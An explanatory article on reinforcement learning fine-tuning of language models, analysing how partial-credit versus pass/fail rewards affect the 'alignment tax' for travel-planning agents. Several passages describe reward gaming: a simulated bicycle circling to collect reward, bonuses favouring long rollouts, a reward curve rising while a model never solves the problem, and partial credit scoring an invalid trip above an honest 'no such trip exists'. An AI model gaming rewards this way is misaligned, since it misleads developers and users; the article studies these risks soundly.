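# The alignment tax of dense, task-specific rewards: what reinforcement learning fine-tuning costs a language model outside the training task

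## Reinforcement learning fine-tuning, reward density and the alignment tax

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a language model further on its own attempts at a task. A scoring rule, called the reward, grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. A model that improves at the task this way can get worse at others, and researchers have borrowed the term "alignment tax" for this loss. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter agents to plan trips, using different rewards. The most detailed reward produced the best planning score, but the agent trained with it averaged 36.7% on unrelated search questions, down from 41.9% just before RL began.

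### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that is asked about the capital of France and continues with more questions about capitals.

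Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by imitation. Developers supply prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of every token in those answers. For an agent, which can call outside tools such as a flight search, each example is a whole transcript of reasoning, tool calls and results. Before any reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,198 successful transcripts from a stronger model, with an average of 9.2 tool calls each. The resulting model is the starting checkpoint for reinforcement learning.

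RL fine-tuning does not need example answers. The model makes a complete attempt at the task, including any tool calls (a rollout), and a reward function gives it a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers can do without a reward model when a program can check the result, such as a sum or a travel budget. Training also makes bad attempts less likely, which imitating good examples does not do directly.

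Narrow training like this is now routine. Lambert describes a popular but far from universal recipe in which a laboratory uses extensive RL to train separate specialists in different domains, then distils them into one final model that learns to match their predictions. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. A laboratory can presumably tolerate a specialist's losses in other domains if it uses the specialist only as a teacher in its own domain, but a developer who deploys the specialist directly cannot.

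### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Wu and colleagues used for their travel agent. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward, against which each attempt is judged. GRPO drops that network and compares the rewards of several attempts at the same prompt.

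For a prompt $q$, the current model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ samples $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$. Wu and colleagues used $G = 8$; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The reward function scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each rollout receives an advantage, which measures how far it stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and two of eight rollouts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes no reward signal at all. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the division still works.)

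Training then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase an objective that has one term for each token $t$ of each rollout $i$:

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \tilde{\rho}_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

The objective averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout, then over the group, then over the prompts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability for token $t$ divided by that of $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\tilde{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The objective increases with $\rho_{i,t}$ when the advantage is positive, so the update makes the token more likely, while a negative advantage has the opposite effect.

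Clipping limits how far a single round of updates can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token in a good rollout once that probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops rewarding decreases for a token in a bad rollout once the probability falls to 0.8 times its old value. $A_i$ has no token index, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training therefore penalizes a sensible hotel search in a failed plan along with the mistake that made the plan fail.

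The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is optional. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}\right]$$

*DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL divergence token by token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and its value varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model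 close to its starting point. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the term to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and Wu and colleagues also omit it.

The KL term matters for losses on other tasks because, without it, nothing in the objective keeps the model close to its starting checkpoint. Clipping compares the model only with the version that produced the latest rollouts, so many small permitted steps can add up to a large change. Even when the term is included, it is computed on rollouts from the training prompts, so it directly restrains the model's behaviour on those prompts and affects other tasks only indirectly. Wu and colleagues trained with all their rewards under the same settings, so the missing penalty cannot by itself explain why one reward did worse than another on search questions.

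### Two kinds of dense reward

Suppose a user asks for a three-day trip that stays under budget, uses a hotel that exists, repeats no restaurant, and includes a flight home. One rollout meets every requirement except the budget, and another meets only one of the four.

A sparse reward is given only for full success, so both rollouts score 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a typical example from question answering, where the reward is 1 if a checker judges the response equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit reward counts the requirements met, so the two trips would score 0.75 and 0.25. If they made up the whole group, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would push the model towards the trip that met more requirements, even though both failed.

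A per-step reward scores the steps within a rollout separately. It might credit the flight search and the hotel search and penalise the step that exceeded the budget. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for mathematics in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, +1 and −1, their tokens get advantages of +1, 0 and −1. Training on a single rollout can therefore make some of its tokens more likely and others less likely.

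Researchers use "dense" for both partial credit at the end of a rollout and credit for each step, but the two affect the update differently. Partial credit changes how whole rollouts rank against each other, while every token in a rollout still shares one advantage. Per-step credit changes which parts of a rollout training reinforces. The two travel-planning studies that compare reward densities use "dense" to mean partial credit at the end of the rollout. Wu and colleagues describe their rewards as trajectory-level and leave step-level bonuses to future work. A performance loss under their detailed reward is therefore not, on its own, evidence about per-step rewards.

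Density is also a matter of degree. Wu and colleagues tried an intermediate reward, which they call semi-sparse, that credits the agent for satisfying all the commonsense rules or all of the user's hard constraints, but gives nothing for satisfying only some of either. The rule-based reward in *DeepSeek-R1* scores correctness and adds a separate score for putting the reasoning inside the right tags.

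### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

The term "alignment tax" originally concerned safety and usefulness. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described a general worry that aligned models, meaning helpful, honest and harmless ones, might be weaker than unaligned models. They tested this with a very mild intervention, comparing scores with and without a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. They discussed these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

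*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the pretrained model GPT-3 in three steps: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, fitting a reward model to people's rankings of answers, and reinforcement learning with PPO against that reward model. People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an alignment tax.

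Their remedy was to mix pretraining back in. The full objective was

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The first part is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, less a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The second rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text, with weight $\gamma$. Ouyang and colleagues found a value of $\gamma$ that reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP while reducing the reward only slightly. Raising the KL weight $\beta$ instead cut the reward substantially and never fully restored either score. That fits the limitation of the KL penalty noted above, since pretraining text covers material that the RL prompts do not. Even with pretraining text mixed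 in, InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation, although it overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a loss of ability "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable", so a safety technique with a high tax might go unused. Some writers therefore define the tax to include the extra development time and money needed to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, as well as any loss of ability. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay, uses this broad definition and argues that the tax can be negative. Its main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and also so much more useful that laboratories adopted it for competitive reasons. One commenter replied that the tax cannot be negative, because a developer who asked raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm would probably get an even more capable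 model. They disagree largely because the essay compares the aligned model with the same model before alignment, while the commenter compares it with the best unaligned model that someone could have built.

A narrower definition settles that question. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as a difference between two evaluation scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

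$\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $D_{\text{eval}}$, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model, and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training. A positive value means that the score fell after safety training.

### The term in task-specific training

For a travel agent, the alignment tax is the out-of-distribution (OOD) score of the starting checkpoint, usually the SFT model, minus the OOD score after RL fine-tuning. OOD tests differ from the training task in content, tools or format. For the 7B travel agent, the tax is 41.9 − 36.7 = 5.2 points. The result depends heavily on the baseline, because the pretrained 7B model, before SFT, averaged 18.1% on the same questions, and compared with that score the agent gains 18.6 points.

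Ouyang and colleagues accepted some loss of reading comprehension in exchange for a model that followed instructions better and made up facts less often. Wu and colleagues' model lost some skill at search questions and became better at planning trips, a trade that didn't involve anyone's values. The argument about incentives to deploy unaligned models therefore applies only weakly to Wu and colleagues' result, and "specialisation cost" would describe the loss at least as well as "alignment tax".

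"Forgetting" is the other candidate, and it fits if the model has lost an ability, but a lower score is not enough to establish that. Sun and colleagues treat much of the tax from safety training as forgetting, caused by updates that disturb parameters older skills depend on. Their remedy removes the conflicting part of each update. They also list other possible contributors, including the training data, the optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks.

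A weakness in a narrowly trained model counts as an alignment tax only if the RL caused it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL on reasoning problems, had limited ability in writing and open-domain question answering. Because R1-Zero skipped SFT, it may never have acquired those skills in usable form. Showing a tax would require scores from before and after the RL.

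The difference can also be negative, meaning that training on one task improved the others. *DeepSeekMath* describes a model fine-tuned with RL on questions from only two mathematics collections, with other SFT questions deliberately left out. The model improved on every benchmark in the evaluation, including those outside the two collections, but all of them were mathematics tests and so fairly close to the training task. Lambert cites a broader case, the open model Tülu 3, which kept its abilities across a wide range of tasks after RL on mathematics prompts alone, and takes it as a sign that RL tends to leave general abilities intact. Together with the experiments on InstructGPT and on safety training, these results show that fine-tuning can lower, preserve or raise scores elsewhere, but none of them compares OOD scores under rewards of different density. Wu and colleagues varied the reward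 and held the starting checkpoints, data and other settings fixed, so their five-point loss is evidence about the choice of reward.

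## Writing the reward: what partial credit changes in training

Rewarding only fully valid plans matches exactly what the user of a travel agent wants, but a weak model earns that reward too rarely to learn much from it. After supervised fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced a fully valid plan for 6.9% of test queries, and their 7B model did so for 19.7%.

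With a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight rollouts that all fail. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. At a 7% success rate, this probability is about 0.56, so the model gets no update from more than half of its groups. At 20%, it is about 0.17.

The real share of groups with no success is probably higher, because queries differ in difficulty. Suppose the model never solves half the queries and solves each of the others 14% of the time. Its average success rate is still 7%, but 65% of groups contain no success.

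Partial credit lets the model learn from many of these groups, because eight failed plans seldom satisfy exactly the same rules. The benefit is largest early in training. Once each rollout succeeds 60% of the time, all eight fail in fewer than one group in a thousand, although the hardest queries can keep producing empty groups for much longer.

### Learning from near misses

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this in a deliberately simple setting. They trained models to produce one exact line, a 68-character film quotation about a box of chocolates. Their sparse reward paid 1 if the response contained the line, less a penalty for extra text. Their dense reward used edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. With $D$ as the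 distance from the response to the target and $n$ as the length of the longer string, the reward was

$$r_{\text{dense}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

This partial-credit reward helped most when the model succeeded rarely, but not never, before training. Qwen3-1.7B produced the line 0.5% of the time before RL, 10% after training with the sparse reward, and 49% after training with the edit-distance reward. Qwen2-1.5B started at 0.3% and reached 0.7% with the sparse reward and 7% with edit distance. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and learned the line almost perfectly with either reward. Qwen3-8B never produced the line in 10,000 samples before training, and neither reward taught it to.

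Edit distance also had a drawback. When Clay and colleagues took a copy of the 1.7B model that they had already taught the line and trained it further with each reward, the edit-distance version ended with fewer exact matches than the sparse version. They suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to produce the exact string instead of a close approximation. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since a response with one wrong character already scores about 0.985 and correcting it adds only about 0.015. Under the sparse reward, the same correction raises the score from 0 to 1.

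Clay and colleagues repeated the comparison on a single competition algebra problem, with a 32-billion-parameter model as judge. The judge gave credit for five steps towards the solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before RL, 10% after training with the sparse reward and 92% after training with partial credit. Another copy, which they had first trained to avoid the correct answer, never solved the problem under either reward. But its average partial-credit reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the right answer, so a developer who looked only at the reward curve would have seen steady improvement.

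These experiments show that partial credit can make a rare behaviour learnable, at least when training and testing use the same line or problem. They compare reward densities only on the training task, so they provide no evidence about the alignment tax.

### Small differences, large updates

The division by the standard deviation in GRPO has a side effect that matters more with partial credit than with a pass mark. Suppose that seven of eight plans score $x$ and the remaining plan satisfies one extra rule, which gives it $x + \delta$. The group's mean is $x + \delta/8$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8$, so the advantages are

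$$A_{\text{best}} = \frac{7\delta/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65, \qquad A_{\text{others}} = \frac{-\delta/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx -0.38$$

The gap $\delta$ cancels, so one extra rule out of a dozen produces the same advantages as one fully valid plan alongside seven worthless ones. The tiny constant in the denominator matters only when $\delta$ is also tiny. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, contains the same calculation with a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, giving 2.47 and −0.35. It also proves more generally that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group whose rewards are not all equal. A group of near-identical failures therefore has as much weight in training as a group containing both successes and failures.

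A success in the group largely removes the problem. For example, if a fully valid plan scores 5, six flawed plans score 2.75 each and a flawed plan that satisfies one extra rule scores 2.875, the valid plan gets an advantage of 2.64, the six get −0.40 each and the last gets −0.23. The extra rule barely matters because the success accounts for nearly all of the spread. Small differences dominate only in groups without a success, which are the groups that partial credit brings into training.

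Whether this is harmful depends on what causes the small differences. An extra satisfied rule can be real progress, and Clay and colleagues' 1.7B model evidently learned from such progress. But a difference can come from luck or a scoring mistake. Wu and colleagues use a separate model to convert each written itinerary into structured data before checking the rules, so a conversion error could make one of two otherwise identical plans score a point lower. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards, so halving the variance doubles the minimum noise.

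Experiments support this. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), GRPO without division by the standard deviation produced better and more varied answers when the reward was a learned, noisy score of answer quality. The division made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more severe failure in agents that received a small extra reward for accurate predictions. The agents settled into situations that were easy to predict, and the runs that collapsed differed from the harmless ones only in using the division. The worst case was again a group in which every attempt at the real task had failed.

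Partial credit may increase the alignment tax, but this is a hypothesis. It produces more updates, and some of these may reinforce differences between outputs that have little to do with success. The extra changes to the model could then disturb abilities that the training task does not exercise. The increase in updates follows from the arithmetic, but the effect on other abilities needs evidence from out-of-distribution (OOD) tests.

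Another experiment by Clay and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that noise explains the losses of Wu and colleagues' agent outside travel planning. They trained the open model OLMo 3 with random rewards, so every difference in reward within a group was noise. With 100 mathematics prompts, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while scores on a broad knowledge test and an instruction-following test fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 prompts from several domains, all the scores collapsed. Travel queries are a narrow set of prompts, so by analogy, noisy updates should mostly damage travel planning, but the agent became much better at it. If partial credit caused the agent's losses on other tasks, a consistent push towards whatever earns points seems a likelier explanation than noise. That explanation is untested, and random rewards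 only roughly approximate those from a rule checker.

### What the theory of reward shaping guarantees

Reinforcement learning researchers have long known that extra rewards can change what an agent learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward for approaching the goal on each lap.

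Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. A designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, which assigns a number to every state $s$ that the agent can be in. Each move from $s$ to a new state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could rise with closeness to the goal. Riding towards the goal would earn points and riding away would lose them, so a full circle would earn nothing (ignoring discounting).

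The reason this works is that the potentials cancel over a whole rollout. With states $s_0, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that designers must set the potential of every final state to zero when rollouts have a finite length. Shaping then changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy (way of behaving) gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays best. Klassen shows that the result also holds for each individual decision, because shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action available in state $s$, which leaves their order unchanged.

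Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward, except a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy optimal. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit.

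A sum of rule scores at the end of a rollout is not potential-based shaping. To make it so, a designer would have to add reward when the agent's draft plan satisfied a rule, subtract it when a later booking broke one, and remove any remaining credit at the end. The total would then be the pass mark plus a constant that is the same for all eight rollouts. Since GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the advantages would be the same as with the pass mark alone, and a group of eight failures would still produce no update. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only an algorithm that credits steps separately. Ordinary GRPO assigns one advantage per rollout, so partial credit can help it only by violating the condition that would have made the credit safe.

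Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, nevertheless describe their travel-planning rewards as proper shaping that preserves the optimal policy. Their general formula is

$$r = r_{\text{schema}}\left(\lambda_1 r^{\text{micro}}_{\text{cs}} + \lambda_2 r^{\text{micro}}_{\text{hard}} + \lambda_3 r^{\text{macro}}_{\text{cs}} + \lambda_4 r^{\text{macro}}_{\text{hard}} + \lambda_5 r_{\text{pass}}\right)$$

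The two "micro" terms are the fraction of commonsense rules and the fraction of the user's hard constraints that the plan satisfies. Each "macro" term is 1 if the plan satisfies everything in its category, and $r_{\text{pass}}$ is 1 if it satisfies everything in both. The factor $r_{\text{schema}}$ is 0 for a plan in the wrong format and 1 otherwise. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 gives a partial-credit reward with a maximum of 5. Wu and colleagues' most detailed reward, which they call SUM, combines the same quantities. If only $\lambda_5$ is above zero, a plan earns a reward only when it satisfies every rule and constraint.

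The claim about the optimal policy is correct under the condition Zhu and colleagues state, that every query has at least one feasible plan. Every fully valid plan, and nothing else, then earns the maximum under each of their weightings, so an agent that always produced valid plans would be optimal under all of them. Wu and colleagues also check that their synthetic queries have solutions. But real users ask for impossible trips. For such a request, the pass mark gives every answer zero, while the sum gives the highest score to whichever invalid plan breaks the fewest rules or those with the lowest weights. An honest reply that no such trip exists would score less than that plan, and under the format rule it would score zero.

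Even with feasible queries, SUM and the pass mark can rank models that are far from perfect differently, although they share a maximum. Suppose there are eight commonsense rules and four hard constraints. An agent that produces a valid plan 20% of the time and otherwise satisfies half of each category has an average SUM reward of $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$. A second agent that never produces a valid plan but always breaks just one commonsense rule averages 2.875. SUM therefore ranks the second agent higher, whereas the pass mark ranks the first higher. Within a group, SUM can likewise reward a safe near miss more than a riskier approach that failed badly this time but would have succeeded on other occasions. These differences affect what the model learns and could also matter outside the training task, though the theory does not predict whether they would make OOD scores better or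 worse.

### The price of per-step credit

Per-step rewards can avoid penalizing the good steps in a failed attempt, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage of this extra information is limited. They show how to fit step rewards to data that contain only each attempt's total reward, and then train on the fitted rewards. If the data cover the relevant actions well enough, learning from totals needs more data than learning from true step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor could still be large for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls, and a weak model's attempts may not cover the actions that lead to success.

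Jia and colleagues also find that rewarding a step for the change it makes in expected success is always valid, while rewarding it for the level of expected success afterward can lead to a worse policy. A step that leaves a promising attempt just as promising should therefore earn nothing.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward of the first kind in 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models of up to 4 billion parameters. They cut each solution to a mathematics problem into six segments at five fixed points and had the model finish the solution several times from each cut. The fraction of these continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success at that point. If this estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.75 over a segment, the segment earns +0.5, which they add to the GRPO advantage of its tokens. They call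 this a Monte-Carlo reward because it relies on random sampling.

The four continuations from each cut made up 91% of the tokens that the model generated in training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with the Monte-Carlo reward therefore completed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO on the same budget.

After equal numbers of updates, the Monte-Carlo reward was ahead by 1.5 percentage points on held-out mathematics problems. At an equal number of generated tokens, it was 14.3 points behind. At equal training time the deficit was 7.8 points, smaller because continuations are quicker to generate than to train on. Cheaper versions lost less, including two that used a learned critic, a small predictor of success that needs no continuations:

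| Per-step reward in Singh and colleagues | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Monte-Carlo, four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Monte-Carlo, two continuations | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte-Carlo, one continuation | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, crediting changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, subtracting predicted success from the result | +0.7 | −0.7 |

(All figures are differences from ordinary GRPO with a pass mark, in percentage points, on Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

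The deficit was smaller when the model could write longer solutions. In most of these runs it could write only 380 tokens, and 73% of its initial solutions hit that limit, so part of what it learned was to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the four-continuation reward trailed by 6.6 points at equal tokens instead of 14.3. In a further study at that limit, Singh and colleagues gave four per-step variants as much training time as ordinary GRPO had used. All four trailed it, the closest two by 1.1 points.

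A separate experiment ignored compute and tested different weights for the Monte-Carlo reward over 32 updates, at a learning rate ten times higher. With a low weight, the result was equivalent to ordinary GRPO to within 3 points. Ordinary GRPO gained only 5.6 points, so that margin could easily hide a modest benefit or harm. With a high weight, accuracy ended 12.4 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. The model's outputs also moved much further from the initial model's, with a KL divergence about 30 times that of the low-weight runs.

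Singh and colleagues compared the reward's updates with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. The two stayed closely aligned even as accuracy halved, so the reward was not simply wrong. The researchers consider the results consistent with over-optimisation, in which a model is trained too hard on a useful signal. This part of the study is the most relevant to the alignment tax, because other researchers have used KL divergence to predict forgetting. But Singh and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematics problems, from MATH and GSM8K, so their results compare reward densities in-domain and cannot show whether any of the models lost abilities elsewhere.

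Their extra computation isn't needed for the travel agents either. A program that has already checked every rule to award a pass mark can add up the results with almost no further computation, so this kind of partial credit needs no additional rollouts. Any objection to it has to be about what it teaches the model.

Another result from the study is relevant to travel planning because it complicates the argument from empty groups. Singh and colleagues also trained on prompts that a critic expected the model to solve about half the time. At the standard learning rate, this raised the share of groups with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting. Accuracy improved in only some settings, and not in those where the share rose most. Turning empty groups into updates is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, so a partial-credit reward has to be judged by what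 the extra updates achieve.

### What the designer has to decide

Choosing which parts to credit partly determines which shortcuts are available. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour long rollouts or delay the end of the task. Giving each bonus only once avoids the accumulation but can still change which rollouts receive the highest reward. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe a football-playing robot with a bonus for reaching the ball, where the accumulated bonuses can outweigh the reward for scoring. Clay and colleagues anticipated a similar problem in their algebra experiment and deducted 0.3 from responses that went round in circles without reaching the answer.

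Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any overall scale. Some weights are easy to overlook. In the example with eight commonsense rules and four hard constraints, the fractions make each hard constraint worth twice as much as a commonsense rule, even if the designer didn't intend it. The category terms then add a full point for completing a category. Clay and colleagues used weights that rise towards the end of the solution (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25), with a score of 1 for the correct answer. They reasoned that with equal credit for each step, a model might learn to complete only the first few steps instead of risking the rest.

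Whether to reward format is a separate decision. Both travel-planning studies give zero to a plan in the wrong format, regardless of its content. Under a pass mark this changes little for a weak model, because nearly all of its plans score zero anyway. The effect is much stronger with partial credit. If seven plans score 2.75 and an eighth scores zero for a format error, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so training reinforces seven invalid plans for being in the right format. A model that has learned one answer format this firmly might do worse on tasks that expect another, which would show up as an alignment tax even if its knowledge were intact. Leaving format out of the reward also has risks. Singh and colleagues' default checker accepted answers outside the required box, and in some runs the model gradually stopped using it. A strict checker prevented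 this without lowering accuracy.

A designer must also decide when to stop giving partial credit. Zhu and colleagues tried a curriculum that starts with all five terms, then drops the two fractions, and ends with the pass mark alone. Their 8B model spent 100, 300 and 100 training steps on the three stages, and their 32B model spent 50, 350 and 100. Wu and colleagues also tested a reward that moves from SUM to the pass mark. Switching too early is risky for a small model, since all five of Zhu and colleagues' 8B runs with only the pass mark collapsed. Switching late means still rewarding near misses after the model has become good enough to learn from its successes. A designer could switch once the share of groups with no valid plan is small, rather than fix the steps in advance.

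## Measuring what is lost outside the training task

A developer can check whether a reward has damaged an AI travel agent's other abilities by comparing the agent's scores on other tasks before and after RL. The size of the measured loss, and sometimes the ranking of two rewards, depends on the starting point, the tests, the grading, the checkpoint and the number of training runs. The main cross-domain experiments used pass/fail rewards, so they show how to measure a loss but not whether a dense reward makes it larger.

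### Choosing the baseline

Let $O$ be a model's score on OOD tests and $I$ its score on new items from the training task. If a run starts from checkpoint 0 and uses reward $R$, its tax and its in-domain gain are

$$T_R = O_0 - O_R, \qquad G_R = I_R - I_0$$

The choice of checkpoint 0 determines what the tax means. Comparing the finished agent with the untuned model measures the whole pipeline, including SFT, which matters to someone deciding whether to fine-tune at all. Comparing it with the SFT checkpoint measures what RL did. Neither comparison shows what the density of the reward did. That takes a second run with a sparse reward, from the same SFT checkpoint and with the same data and settings. The effect of density is then

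$$T_{\text{dense}} - T_{\text{sparse}} = O_{\text{sparse}} - O_{\text{dense}}$$

Comparing the final scores of models trained with dense and sparse rewards cancels out their shared starting score, so a dense reward can do worse than a sparse one without causing any tax. Suppose a model starts with an OOD score of 40. If a sparse pass/fail reward raises the score to 43 and a dense partial-credit reward leaves it at 40, the dense reward has produced three points less improvement without making the model worse than it was before training.

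An invented example shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Two teams start from the same untuned model, fine-tune it on different example transcripts, and then run RL with different rewards.

| OOD score (invented) | Team A, pass mark | Team B, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 30 | 30 |
| SFT checkpoint | 45 | 38 |
| After RL | 42 | 37 |
| Tax from the SFT checkpoint | 3 | 1 |
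| Tax from the untuned model | −12 | −7 |

Which reward looks better depends on the baseline. The partial-credit agent lost less from its SFT checkpoint (one point instead of three), but the pass-mark agent gained more over the untuned model (twelve points instead of seven). Neither ranking is reliable evidence about the rewards, because the teams also used different SFT data. If they had shared an SFT checkpoint, changing the baseline would have added the same amount to both taxes and left the ranking unchanged. Wu and colleagues' rewards did share one, so the baseline affects only whether their agent appears to have lost or gained.

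It is hard to change only the reward between training runs. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes runs that share a model, learning rate, group size and KL penalty, but the dense runs also replaced any group whose rollouts all scored the same, while the binary run kept such groups. The researchers did this deliberately to show the binary run stalling. In a study of the alignment tax, the same choice would make it unclear whether a difference in OOD score came from the reward or from replacing those groups.

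### Choosing tests at several distances

Results on a single OOD benchmark can vary widely depending on how closely it resembles the training task, so a suite of tests is more useful. For a travel-planning agent, the closest useful test asks for the same kind of plan in another format, such as a table instead of a day-by-day itinerary. A more distant test keeps the multi-step tool use but changes the tools, for example from flight searches to web searches. General-knowledge questions without tools are more distant again. The suite should also include instruction-following tests, in case the format rule has made the model rigid.

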